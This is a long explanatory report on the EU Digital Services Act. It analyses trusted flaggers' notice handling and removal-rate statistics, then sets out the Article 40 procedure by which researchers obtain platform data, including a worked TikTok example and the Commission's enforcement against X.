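Neither test defines when a platform's response time begins. Participants in the workshop held by Sekwenz and colleagues disagreed about whether to measure from when they sent a notice or from when the platform acknowledged it. Some acknowledgements never arrive. A platform may also process a large report in batches, which creates several possible end points. Measuring from submission seems fairer, because otherwise a platform could improve its figures by acknowledging notices late. Flaggers would still need a reliable timestamp to prove when they sent a notice.

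Priority under Article 22 cannot mean that platforms always handle trusted flaggers' notices first, because an ordinary user's report of a credible death threat should come before a trusted flagger's report of a counterfeit handbag. According to BVDW, under the draft platforms should handle threats to life or safety promptly, whoever reports them, and balance processing times across types of illegal content. BVDW supports the first idea but fears that the second would create another queue inside the priority queue.

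Flaggers have recorded widely varying response times. e-Enfance saw some platforms act within hours, while others took weeks or never replied. According to heise online, Facebook took seven days to react to vzbv's notice about a fake animal sanctuary selling "handmade" cow shoes for €25 that cost €3 on Temu. Debunk.org waited an average of 75.4 hours for Meta's decisions between April and December 2025. Its weekly averages ranged from 7.4 hours (for 76 reports) to 332.8 hours (for ten).

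Meta's average of three days is too slow to stop short-lived scam adverts. In one scheme that Debunk.org investigated, fraudsters impersonated Interpol and other authorities and offered refunds to people who had already lost money to scams. Individual adverts often ran for only 6 to 15 hours. Removing the page behind an advert could still prevent the next one, even after the first has ended. Undue delay for a scam advert is probably a matter of hours, while a disputed defamation case may deserve several days.

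### The decision and the records it leaves

The platform may remove the item, block it in one country, suspend the account, issue a warning or do nothing. It must tell the flagger what it decided and how to challenge the decision, and it must disclose any use of automation. Flaggers can then use the platform's complaints system or go to an out-of-court dispute body.

In practice, platforms may reply vaguely or not at all. For certain offences, Snapchat, Roblox and Yubo may say only that they have taken appropriate measures, so e-Enfance cannot tell the victim what happened. vzbv and several interviewees in the study by Sekwenz and colleagues received no answer to some notices. One interviewee was certain that an item broke specific laws, but the platform replied that the item did not violate its terms of service. That reply did not address whether the item was illegal, which is what Article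 16 concerns, because a platform's rules may permit something that the law forbids.

If the platform restricts the item, it must also send the affected user a *statement of reasons* for the decision. Platforms file a copy, without personal data, in a public database run by the Commission. They don't have to issue a statement when they leave an item up, so even a complete database cannot show how often a platform refuses trusted flaggers' notices.

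The database is far from complete. Sekwenz and colleagues showed their interviewees screenshots of its entries on trusted flaggers. One flagger had sent dozens of reports but estimated that fewer than ten appeared there. This impression is hard to verify from outside, but a larger study of platforms' own figures supports it.

Platforms also publish *transparency reports*, which give totals instead of individual decisions. Since July 2025 they have had to collect the data for these in a common format, and the first harmonised reports cover the second half of that year. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight large social networks with the 630 million statements the same companies filed in the database. Both sources should cover the same actions prompted by trusted flaggers.

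| Platform | Actions in its transparency report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,116 | 809 |
| X | 922 | none |
| Instagram | 476 | 208 |
| Snapchat | 407 | 390 |
| Pinterest | 362 | none |
| TikTok | 120 | 163 |
| YouTube | 84 | 1 |
| LinkedIn | none | none |

The database contains 1,571 actions in total and the reports 3,487, so more than half appear to be missing from the database. X accounts for a large part of the gap. It filed statements about illegal content, but Trujillo and colleagues note that it didn't specify what kind of notice had led to them. TikTok, by contrast, has more actions in the database than in its report.

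Late filing may explain some of the differences. The median delay between a decision and its appearance in the database was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X, while LinkedIn and Snapchat filed almost immediately. Flaggers in the interviews also suspected that platforms record the removal of illegal content as an ordinary breach of their terms. Either way, a regulator who relied on the database alone would badly underestimate how much trusted flaggers do.

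### The first annual reports

Article 22(3) requires each trusted flagger to publish an annual report that gives the number of notices by company, type of content and action taken, and explains how the flagger stays independent. The report does not have to state how long platforms took to respond or how many notices were wrong. Most of the reports published in early 2026 were the flagger's first.

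e-Enfance made 4,150 requests for the removal of content or accounts in 2025. Only 1,946 of them concerned online platforms and fell under its trusted flagger status. Another 2,199 concerned private messaging services, which Article 22 does not cover, and five went to hosting companies. More than half of the association's requests therefore had no legal claim to priority, even though the harm may have been just as serious. For five of the very large platforms, the results were as follows.

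| Platform | Items reported | Items removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| Instagram | 326 | 181 | 56% |
| Snapchat | 227 | 97 | 43% |
| X | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| YouTube | 52 | 18 | 35% |

The platforms in this table removed 1,156 of 1,691 items, or 68%. The plain average of their five removal rates is only 48%, because TikTok received 60% of the items and had the highest removal rate. Without TikTok, the overall rate falls to 46%.

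The pooled rate shows what share of all the items came down. The plain average counts each platform equally, so it better reflects how a typical platform behaved, although X and YouTube had so few cases that a handful of different decisions would noticeably change their rates. A headline of "68% removed" would be accurate but would make four of the five platforms look better than they were.

The printed percentages can also disagree with the counts. e-Enfance gives a 70% removal rate for Google's blogging service Blogger, but its counts of 34 removals from 63 notices make 54%. It gives a 30% rate for Facebook without the counts, so that rate can't be checked.

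Response rates are an even poorer guide to how much content platforms remove. X answered all 65 notices but removed 15 items. YouTube answered 96% of its notices and removed about a third of the reported content.

Point de Contact had a much higher removal rate. Its 29,640 notifications in 2025 led to 28,800 removals, or 97%, according to the EU-funded portal Better Internet for Kids. The rate was 99.88% in its child protection category. For intimate images shared without the subject's consent, it was only 64%, according to INHOPE. The overall rate is still high because categories with high removal rates supplied most of the cases, as TikTok did for e-Enfance.

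The law probably explains the difference between the categories. A sexual image of a child is illegal regardless of consent, but an intimate image of an adult is illegal only if that person did not consent, which a moderator cannot tell from the picture. Platforms may therefore have doubted some of Point de Contact's notices in good faith.

vzbv reported fake shops, unsafe products and misleading health claims on 13 platforms between June and December 2025. The platforms deleted about half of the items. Instagram, Amazon, Facebook and eBay generally responded to the notices, according to heise online, but vzbv complained to Germany's Digital Services Coordinator about Google, the company whose subsidiary YouTube had pioneered the idea of trusted flaggers.

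Debunk.org recorded the highest rate, 99.8%. It sent Meta 1,468 reports between 11 April and 31 December 2025, and 1,465 led to enforcement. The reports covered 26,255 Facebook pages, many of which promoted illegal gambling or fake medical treatments. Debunk.org estimates that this enforcement also removed 5.9 million adverts.

### Why a removal rate cannot show who was wrong

A platform may reject a notice because the flagger misjudged the law, because the platform ignored clear evidence, or because the notice was correct but incomplete. Each of these rejections lowers the removal rate by the same amount.

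High acceptance rates are ambiguous too. Meta may have accepted nearly all of Debunk.org's reports because they were careful and well documented, as the organisation says, or because Meta accepts trusted flaggers' reports without much checking. The first explanation seems more likely here, because the reports concerned scams using fake doctors and faked police agencies, and Meta's own rules prohibit fraud. An acceptance rate of 99.8% would be a reason for concern if the reports were about political speech.

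Removal rates depend on the content as much as on the platform. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported 301 items to five large platforms, mostly hate speech, threats and insults. Qualified lawyers had judged each one highly likely to be illegal. After reports and internal complaints, X had removed 74% of the items reported to it and TikTok 38%. The order was reversed for e-Enfance, with TikTok at 83% and X at 23%.

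HateAid was testing ordinary users' rights and became a trusted flagger only near the end of the test, so its figures do not measure how platforms treat trusted flaggers' notices under Article 22. It also acknowledges that its sample was unrepresentative. Even so, the reversal suggests that one flagger's results are not a reliable basis for ranking platforms. X may act faster on a German insult than on an account that humiliates a French schoolgirl, or the two organisations' notices may have differed in quality.

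"Removal" can refer to different outcomes. Some platforms block an item in France but leave it available elsewhere, which e-Enfance regards as insufficient for victims. An item may also disappear because its owner deleted it while the notice was pending. If flaggers don't record these outcomes separately, a platform can look more responsive than it was.

Someone independent would have to examine the notices to find out who made the mistake. HateAid's test, in which it took 50 disputes to out-of-court bodies, illustrates how this might work. The bodies had decided 25 disputes by the end of the test. In 20 of those, they agreed that the content was illegal and asked for its removal. In most of the others, the platform had already taken the item down. The platforms had evidently been wrong in many cases, but HateAid had chosen items that it considered clearly illegal, so the result is weak evidence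 about borderline notices.

A fairer check would have reviewers judge a random sample of trusted flaggers' notices, including those the platform accepted, without knowing what the platform decided. Sampling only refused notices would reveal illegal material wrongly left online but not lawful speech wrongly removed. Coordinators could use the results when deciding whether to investigate a flagger, and the Commission could use them against a platform.

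### Why the totals do not match

According to the Commission figure cited by Euroconsumers, trusted flaggers send 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, which amounts to about 800 a month from all trusted flaggers together. That total looks impossible given the annual reports, which show that Debunk.org alone had about 3,000 pages a month removed and that Point de Contact sent nearly 2,500 notifications a month.

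Much of the contradiction disappears when the figures use the same units. Debunk.org sent Meta its 26,255 pages in 1,468 reports, or about 170 a month, averaging 18 pages each. That average is just below Meta's limit of 20 links per submission, so the limit probably affected the number of reports. e-Enfance sent about 160 notices a month as a trusted flagger. Together, the two would account for about 330 of the 800, which is plausible if the Commission counts submissions.

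e-Enfance describes itself as the flagger that sends social media platforms more notices than any other in Europe. By number of submissions it is ahead of Debunk.org, whose total covers less than nine months. Counted by the pages or accounts involved, it would be far behind.

Point de Contact's numbers are harder to reconcile with the Commission's figure, because its notifications and removals both seem to refer to individual items. Many of its notices may have gone to companies that the Commission's figure doesn't cover. INHOPE reports that the hotline has asked lawmakers to extend priority to hosting services and internet access providers, which suggests that it often needs their help. The figure of 800 a month may also describe an earlier period, and the number of trusted flaggers has grown quickly.

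The harmonised reports are the closest published check. In them, Trujillo and colleagues found 3,487 actions by eight social networks, or about 580 a month, which is the same order of magnitude as 800. These were 0.3% of all the actions those networks took after notices. The percentages are not directly comparable, because this one is a share of actions rather than notices and the sample leaves out marketplaces, app stores and search engines. Both suggest a very small share.

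Some notices from trusted flaggers may be missing from the official count. Google runs an older programme through which copyright owners can submit thousands of notifications a day, and it lets members who become trusted flaggers keep using the same forms. If Google counts notices sent through those forms separately, its trusted flagger figures would leave out most of the work of the many flaggers who specialise in intellectual property.

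Different units cannot explain every discrepancy. TikTok reported 120 actions prompted by trusted flaggers in the second half of 2025, while e-Enfance counted 845 removals by TikTok over the whole year. For both figures to be right, at least 725 of those removals must have come in the first half, and more if other trusted flaggers prompted any of the 120 actions.

TikTok's procedure may explain this. According to HateAid, TikTok first checks reports of illegal content automatically against its own community guidelines, and sends them to a human for legal review only if it finds no violation. If TikTok counts removals from that first check as enforcement of its guidelines, the trusted flagger total would exclude most of e-Enfance's successful notices.

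## How researchers are vetted for access to non-public platform data

Only TikTok's internal records could show how it counts the removals that followed e-Enfance's notices. Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers request such records from very large platforms if their project concerns systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against those risks.

Researchers can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data, such as posts and comments, under paragraph 12. For data that the public cannot see, such as the videos a platform recommended to a particular group of users, they apply to a Digital Services Coordinator under paragraph 4. Only researchers on the paragraph 4 route become "vetted researchers".

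### Who decides on each route

On the public route, the platform decides who qualifies. It must then give access "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible, according to the text of Article 40 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The law sets no deadline in days. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, says a coordinator cannot make the request on a researcher's behalf.

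Researchers who think a platform has wrongly refused them access can complain to a coordinator or the Commission. But the Commission does not give opinions on individual cases and steps in only if it suspects a systematic infringement, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), which the Commission's own research service wrote.

This leaves companies a lot of discretion. In *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) found that application forms ranged from eight questions at Snap to 55 at Meta. Some researchers reported that platforms had rejected them for living outside the EU, which Article 40 does not allow as a reason. Others had to narrow their projects repeatedly before the platform would decide.

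TikTok gives academics a programming interface but restricts civil society organisations to a closed computing environment, which limits what they can analyse. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a Berlin-based organisation, objects that paragraph 12 does not distinguish between types of researcher. The paragraph's wording supports this objection because it expressly includes people affiliated to not-for-profit bodies. The Commission has criticised X for restrictive eligibility rules and slow reviews, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

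The home coordinator decides on requests for non-public data. The platform can object only to handing over particular data, not to the researcher, so it can't keep out a team because the team's last study embarrassed the company.

Paragraph 4 can also cover data that users can see but that the platform leaves out of its research tools, such as the labels on posts. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to check first whether the access route for public data would be enough. If another source exists, the applicant has to justify the request, for instance by showing that the data from that source are unreliable.

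### What a researcher must show

Article 40(8) of the DSA lists the conditions for becoming a vetted researcher, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* specifies what the application must contain. The regulation is a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the DSA empowered the European Commission to write. The Commission adopted it in July 2025, and it has been in force since 29 October 2025.

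| Condition | What the applicant supplies | Does it apply to public data too? |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation to a research organisation | An employment contract or proof of another legal tie | No |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration | Yes |
| Disclosed funding | The funder, and the amount, nature and duration of the support | Yes |
| Data security and confidentiality | An account of the risks and the safeguards against them | Yes |
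| Necessity and proportionality | Reasons why the project needs these data for this period | Yes |
| A purpose tied to systemic risk | A description of the planned research | Yes |
| Free publication | A commitment to publish the results free of charge | No |

Coimisiún na Meán expects applicants to show that they are independent, and disclosing a commercial interest is not enough. But the delegated act requires only a declaration of independence from commercial interests relevant to the project, which is much less than Belgium's coordinator requires of applicants for trusted flagger status. A researcher's false declaration could be hard to spot, although the coordinator can check it against the funding details.

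To meet the funding condition, applicants can list a grant application that the funder is still considering, according to the delegated act's recitals. The Center for User Rights, a project of the German civil rights group GFF, instead tells applicants that their research must already have funding. The difference matters to small teams, whose funders may want to know that the data will arrive before paying for a study.

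Vetted researchers must publish their results but may not share the underlying data with anyone outside the approved team, including a journal's reviewers. Another team that wants to check a finding has to apply separately for the same data.

### Civil society organisations and researchers outside the EU

The DSA takes its definition of a research organisation from the EU's Copyright Directive. Universities and research institutes fit it easily. According to the Center for User Rights, the organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public interest mission that a member state recognises.

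*DSA Recital 97*, in the DSA's preamble, widens this definition. Research organisations may include civil society organisations that do scientific research "with the primary goal of supporting their public interest mission", so research does not have to be the organisation's main purpose.

The word "may" leaves the coordinator some discretion. A digital rights group that regularly publishes studies and explains its methods should have a good case. A charity that mainly runs a helpline would have a weaker one, even if it knows more about the harm than most academics. An analyst at the charity could still take part through a university, because the delegated act accepts any form of legal association with a research organisation as proof of affiliation.

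An organisation that fails this test can still ask for publicly accessible data. But the platform decides who gets those data, so the groups that find it hardest to qualify with a public authority depend on the company's judgement. TikTok, for example, has separate rules for civil society.

Researchers outside the EU may apply through either route, provided they study risks within the EU. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40* quotes the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who found nothing in the DSA that requires researchers or their institutions to be in the EU. A university in Toronto, for example, has no coordinator in its own country, so it would have to apply directly to the one in the platform's home country.

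If an application involves sending personal data abroad, the request to the platform must address the need for a transfer mechanism that complies with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A coordinator may also take longer over such an application, or over one that raises concerns about the EU's security.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a team at a university in Vienna wants to know whether TikTok recommends more extreme dieting videos to 13- to 17-year-olds in Austria the longer they watch. To get non-public data from TikTok for this study, the team would have to follow the Digital Services Act's rules for vetting researchers.

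**The data catalogue.** The team starts with TikTok's data catalogue. Article 6 of the delegated act requires very large platforms to publish a catalogue describing the data researchers may request, their structure and the platform's suggested means of access. Platforms must update it regularly, particularly after new risk assessments and audits. TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* groups its examples of data under four headings, including one for public health, minors and well-being. TikTok suggests giving access through its closed computing environment or through Dropbox.

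Public data would show which dieting videos exist and how many likes they have, but not which teenagers received them. The team therefore applies for non-public data through the DSA data access portal, a website run by the Commission. To study YouTube as well, it would need to apply separately.

It asks for records from 5,000 randomly chosen teenage accounts and 5,000 adult ones over 90 days. The records should list every video TikTok recommended, in order, with the time each person spent watching it. Random codes should replace the account names.

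The team has to justify each part of this request. It needs the order of the videos to see whether recommendations became more extreme, and data on adults to tell whether teenagers were treated differently. It doesn't ask for names, private messages or exact locations because the study doesn't need them. Because the study would follow minors' viewing habits in detail, the team should also prepare a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

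The team can apply to the Austrian coordinator or directly to Coimisiún na Meán, since TikTok has its main EU establishment in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers in the EU to apply to the coordinator in their own country because it expects many applications. The Austrian coordinator would check whether the application meets the conditions and forward it to Coimisiún na Meán with an initial assessment. The team should still write in English, because Coimisiún na Meán considers only documents in English or Irish.

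Coimisiún na Meán must take the Austrian assessment into account when it decides on the application. It has 80 working days from the day the team applied. The Austrian coordinator has no separate deadline, so a slower assessment leaves Coimisiún na Meán less time to decide. If Coimisiún na Meán needs more than 80 working days, it must explain the delay and set a new date, but the delegated act does not limit how late that date can be.

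If Coimisiún na Meán approves the application, it gives the team vetted status for this one project and sends TikTok a reasoned request. The request states what data TikTok must provide, when access begins and ends, and how the researchers will get it. Coimisiún na Meán also publishes an overview of the request on the portal.

Coimisiún na Meán decides how the team will access the data, regardless of what TikTok has suggested. It could let the team download the data, or require them to use a secure processing environment, where they can analyse the data but not take it away. The environment's operator must give each researcher a personal login, record who has accessed the data and provide enough computing power for the project.

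**Requests for changes.** TikTok then has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give access, or other data that would be enough for the study. Coimisiún na Meán has 15 days to decide.

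**Mediation.** If TikTok disagrees with that decision, it can ask for mediation within five working days, but must pay all the costs. The coordinator doesn't have to take part. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days from TikTok's request to choose a mediator and start, and the mediation can last at most 40 working days. The coordinator may invite the researchers to join. If the sides cannot agree, the coordinator's decision stands.

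TikTok must give access by the date in the reasoned request and tell the coordinator within three working days of doing so. It must also supply the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks, which explain what each field means. It cannot add its own deletion rules or ban standard analysis software unless the request includes such limits.

The table shows the latest date for each step if the team applied on 11 January 2027, everyone used all the time allowed and the coordinator did not extend its first deadline. The dates are not adjusted for public holidays.

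| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned request or refusal | Coimisiún na Meán | 80 working days | 3 May 2027 |
| Request for changes | TikTok | 15 days | 18 May |
| Decision on the changes | Coimisiún na Meán | 15 days | 2 June |
| Request for mediation | TikTok | 5 working days | 9 June |
| Start of mediation | Both | 20 working days | 7 July |
| End of mediation | Both, with the mediator | 40 working days | 31 August |

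Researchers whose application is disputed could therefore wait more than seven months for data. The wait could be longer still, because the DSA gives the platform a "reasonable period", set by the coordinator, to provide access. The delegated act also doesn't specify whether the platform must hand over the data while mediation continues. Its recitals refer to preventing mediation from prolonging the process indefinitely, which suggests the Commission expected some delay.

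A doctoral student who joined the Vienna team halfway through the project would need a new application, and the whole team would need one if it wanted the data for longer.

The coordinator must end a researcher's access if it investigates and finds that the researcher no longer meets the conditions. It must first let the researcher respond. Article 40 does not require the coordinator to suspend access when the investigation opens, so researchers are better protected here than trusted flaggers.

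### Asking for data that outsiders have never seen

The Vienna team had to name the records it wanted without knowing what TikTok stores. It might have asked for "watch time" when TikTok measures several kinds, or overlooked a field that already estimates a user's interest in dieting. Seiling and colleagues call this a basic information asymmetry, since platforms expect precise requests from researchers who cannot see the platforms' databases.

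The necessity condition makes the problem worse. In *Seeing in the dark*, Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) argue that researchers often cannot know in advance which data will explain a risk, so coordinators should accept broad requests for "system-level data". These data describe how a whole service behaves over a period, whereas researchers have usually received samples selected by keyword or hashtag.

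In one of their examples, researchers at New York University wanted to separate the effect of YouTube's algorithm from the effect of users' own choices, which a history of watched videos cannot do. In autumn 2020, they asked users to navigate the site according to randomly assigned rules and recorded what it recommended to them. Viewing histories alone would leave the Vienna team with the same problem, so it should ask for every recommended video, including those the teenagers skipped.

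Botero Arcila and colleagues have a good argument for studies of polarisation, because how far apart people are can't be measured from a few isolated accounts. But not every project needs data from the whole platform. Random samples of teenagers and adults should be enough for the Vienna study, and including records of minors outside those samples would add a privacy risk for little benefit. A coordinator could reasonably accept a broad range of data fields while limiting the number of people whose data is shared.

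The main safeguard against this problem is the data catalogue that Article 6 requires platforms to publish. Botero Arcila and colleagues write that the final act dropped a duty in the draft to provide an overview of the data inventory. Their complaint is still partly valid, because the catalogue covers data that researchers may request, not everything the company holds, and according to the recitals it need not be exhaustive.

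Researchers may request data that is not in the catalogue. The recitals list examples, including individual users' exposure to content, data used to personalise recommendations and results of tests on new features. The published overviews of other teams' requests will become useful as they accumulate. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) has also written a guide to platform datasets.

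This only partly solves the problem, because the platform doesn't have to provide the codebook until it provides the data, and by then the request is fixed. Coimisiún na Meán finds no express procedure for changing a reasoned request after it has been sent, except when the platform asks for changes. So TikTok can try to narrow the request, but the Vienna team cannot add a crucial field it discovers in the codebook.

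The team could apply first for technical documents and then for the data. If the coordinator took its full 80 working days each time, the team would wait 32 weeks for decisions alone. A better process would let vetted researchers make one limited correction after seeing the codebook, or give them the codebook before the coordinator finalises the request.

*Puppets or partners?* (2026) proposes a minimum set of data that every platform would have to make available, including data on coordination between accounts. This would reduce guesswork in applications and make a sparse data catalogue easier to challenge. However, platforms might treat the minimum as the maximum, so the rule would have to let researchers ask for more.

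Article 40 gives researchers access only to data that a platform already has. It does not require TikTok, for example, to start recording which videos users skip so that researchers can study them. A platform that lacks the requested data can ask the coordinator to change the request. The coordinator must then examine whether the platform's reasons are sound and whether the data is only temporarily unavailable.

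### Objections based on trade secrets and security

Platforms have some legitimate secrets to protect. Details of how a system detects spam could help spammers avoid it, and a full description of a ranking algorithm would help a competitor. But a company could also call anything embarrassing a trade secret.

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act gives platforms an express right to refuse a reasoned request or appeal against it, according to Coimisiún na Meán, although a platform can still go to court. A platform can ask for changes to the request, but the coordinator decides whether to make them. The coordinator considers whether the platform has substantiated the danger it claims, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the chosen form of access already reduces that danger.

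According to the delegated act's recitals, commercial considerations may justify changing how researchers get the data but are not automatically a reason to refuse it. If TikTok feared that the Vienna records would reveal its ranking method, the normal response would be to require a secure environment or a confidentiality agreement. If a platform fails to send the coordinator the information the coordinator asks for, the 15-day limit continues to run.

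These rules give a platform little legal basis for withholding data outright. The greater danger is that the platform offers a substitute that looks adequate but makes the study useless. Suppose TikTok offered the team daily totals for each age group instead of individual records. If 1,000 teenagers each received 100 recommendations in a day and 2,000 of those videos were about dieting, the totals would show only that dieting videos made up 2% of recommendations. Every teenager might have seen two such videos, or 40 teenagers might have seen 50 each and the rest none. The team is studying the difference between those two cases, which the totals would not show.

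The law requires the substitute to be "appropriate and sufficient" for the purpose of the request, so Coimisiún na Meán should reject those totals. But it would have to recognise the flaw within 15 days, while relying on a company that knows its own systems far better than the regulator does. It may consult independent experts, who would have to work within the same 15 days.

The researchers would probably spot the problem immediately, but they have no guaranteed chance to comment. The coordinator must tell the principal researcher that the platform has asked for changes, but it can choose whether to ask for more information. A right to reply within, say, five days would be easy to add and would still fit within the deadline.

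The operator of a secure environment must keep logs that allow everything researchers do with the data to be audited. The delegated act allows the platform to be the operator, so TikTok might be able to see which analyses the researchers were running before they published anything. The act also allows a third party to run the environment, which would be better for a study that could embarrass the company.

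## What data researchers have obtained so far

By mid-September 2026, more than ten months after researchers could first apply for non-public data, coordinators had not approved any applications. This account comes from a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, which Bruns (2026) summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers have obtained some publicly accessible data, mainly through Meta's and TikTok's research interfaces, but those interfaces omit much of what ordinary users see. X refused most researchers who asked for access, and has since been fined and lost a court case over it.

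### Asking a platform for public data

The DSA has entitled researchers to publicly accessible data since 2023, but platforms were closing older research tools at about the same time. Twitter ended free access to its data, and the following year Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026).

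X's handling of requests is the best documented, because the Commission investigated it and Republicans on a US congressional committee published the Commission's decision in January 2026. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's findings. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. It told the Commission of only three employees who assessed requests, all part-time. They often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. X sometimes took over a month to reply, but gave applicants two weeks to answer its own questions.

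In May 2024, X accepted 4.7% of applications. This figure covers only one month, though it is sometimes quoted as X's general acceptance rate, and most of the other figures in the published decision are blacked out. A separate tracker, in which researchers share their correspondence with platforms, contained no case of X granting direct access, according to *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026). The tracker isn't a reliable measure of the acceptance rate either, because people with a grievance are probably more likely to contribute, but it does support the Commission's account that X approved very few people.

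X refused many requests for data because it interpreted "systemic risk" narrowly. Marsh and Seiling give the example of a researcher in the United States who wants to study covert campaigns against elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have objected that she was outside the EU, that she was studying what bad actors did on X instead of how X's systems worked, and that her data would not be only about Europe.

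The Commission rejected all three objections. Researchers can be based anywhere, and they may collect data from other countries if this helps them understand a risk in the EU. They may also study how people use a platform, which the law's definition of systemic risk covers.

Other platforms refused requests too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, says in Tech Policy Press' *EU's X Fine Isn't a Threat to Free Speech* that it asked each platform for its 1,000 most-viewed posts, the least burdensome request it could think of, and that every platform refused. Researchers have also reported unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and platforms that wanted to see drafts before publication. Seeing a draft would give a company time to prepare a rebuttal, even if it never asked for a change.

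### What the research interfaces leave out

Approval does not guarantee useful data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, first released in January 2026) compared what two platforms showed users with what the same platforms gave researchers.

They set up sockpuppet accounts on TikTok and Instagram, made to look like those of ordinary users. The accounts interacted mainly with political content during an election campaign, and software saved every recommended post together with all the data the platform sent to the browser. This took more than 200 hours of swiping and collected over 4,000 posts. Between March and June 2025, they then searched for the same posts through TikTok's Research API and the Meta Content Library, the companies' official interfaces for researchers.

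| | TikTok, For You feed | Instagram, Explore feed |
|---|---|---|
| **Election** | German federal election | US presidential election |
| **Collection period** | 8 January to 25 February 2025 | 16 July to 6 November 2024 |
| **Posts researchers could retrieve** | About 75% | About 50% |
| **Data fields available for each post** | 32 of 186 (17%) | 100 of 236 (42%) |

The two kinds of loss multiply, so if every post came with the same number of fields, researchers could obtain about 13% of the fields that TikTok sent to the user's browser (75% of 17%) and about 21% of those that Instagram sent.

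The figures for data fields are the weaker part of the study. TikTok's come from a comparison that other researchers made in July 2023, and Instagram's come from a single post. Many fields may also be technical details that interest no one. But some of the missing ones have names that suggest fact-checking labels, signs of AI-generated content, or limits on how widely a post could spread. Researchers need this information to tell whether a platform acted against a harmful post. The companies don't document these fields, so Bekavac and Mayer had to infer their meaning from the names.

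The Instagram result is also dated. Meta excluded accounts with few followers from its research library because it assumed they mattered little. But Instagram's recommendations gave many small accounts a large audience. Meta has since lowered the minimum number of followers twice, and Bekavac and Mayer calculated how much of their sample each minimum would exclude.

| Minimum number of followers | When Meta applied it | Posts in the sample below the limit |
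|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | From 11 November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | From 10 November 2025 | 2.47% |

The headline figure of 50% corresponds to the oldest limit, so a repeat of the study today would probably find far more of the Instagram posts. The table also shows that the share of posts researchers can find depends heavily on the limit, which Meta chooses. The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible data", and Meta could raise the limit again.

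On TikTok, the main problem seems to be that posts disappear. When the researchers checked their sample on 4 March 2025, a week after collection ended, 76.7% of the posts were still online. They could retrieve a similar share, 75%, through the research interface. This suggests that most of the missing posts were no longer on TikTok, and that TikTok hid relatively few posts that were still public. The researchers could not confirm this because TikTok gives no reason when a post is unavailable.

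In March, only 53.6% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79.2% of the others. Between 7% and 10% of the missing posts, depending on the date of the check, had been played more than a million times. Users may have deleted campaign posts after the election, or TikTok may have removed them for breaking its rules. Either way, researchers who start work after an election miss some of the posts that voters saw.

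Some material reaches the interfaces late or not at all. TikTok can take 48 hours to add a new video, and Meta up to four days to add posts from new accounts. Livestreams are missing, as are Instagram Stories, which normally vanish after 24 hours. Meta also allows only 1,000 queries a week. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, estimate that downloading the comments on a handful of viral posts could use up that allowance.

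Bekavac and Mayer ran one account per platform, each during a different election, and steered both towards politics. Their percentages therefore don't represent all users and are a poor basis for deciding whether TikTok or Instagram is more open. The evidence on delays, follower limits and missing formats is stronger, because much of it comes from the companies' own documentation.

### How the Commission has enforced the rules

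In July 2024, the Commission told X that the company appeared to be breaking the rules on access to public data. It reached the same preliminary view of Meta and TikTok on 24 October 2025, according to DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025). It objected to burdensome application procedures and to tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. By then it had issued preliminary findings on researcher access against four platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*. After a preliminary finding, the company can see the evidence and respond before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

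The only fine so far came on 5 December 2025, when the Commission ordered X to pay €120 million. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that this was the first penalty under the DSA and smaller than observers had expected. Of the total, €40 million was for failures on researcher access, and the rest was for misleading blue ticks and a defective advertising archive.

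The Commission used the decision to settle several disputed points about public data. Platforms may not charge researchers for access unless they also offer a free alternative, and they may not reject people for having no institutional affiliation. They also may not use their terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping (using software to collect data directly from a website). The Commission said such a ban is "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12".

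Researchers don't need permission before they scrape, since waiting for it could cause an undue delay. X can still detect and block them, and they would then have to prove they were eligible. A cautious university might well ask first and accept the delay.

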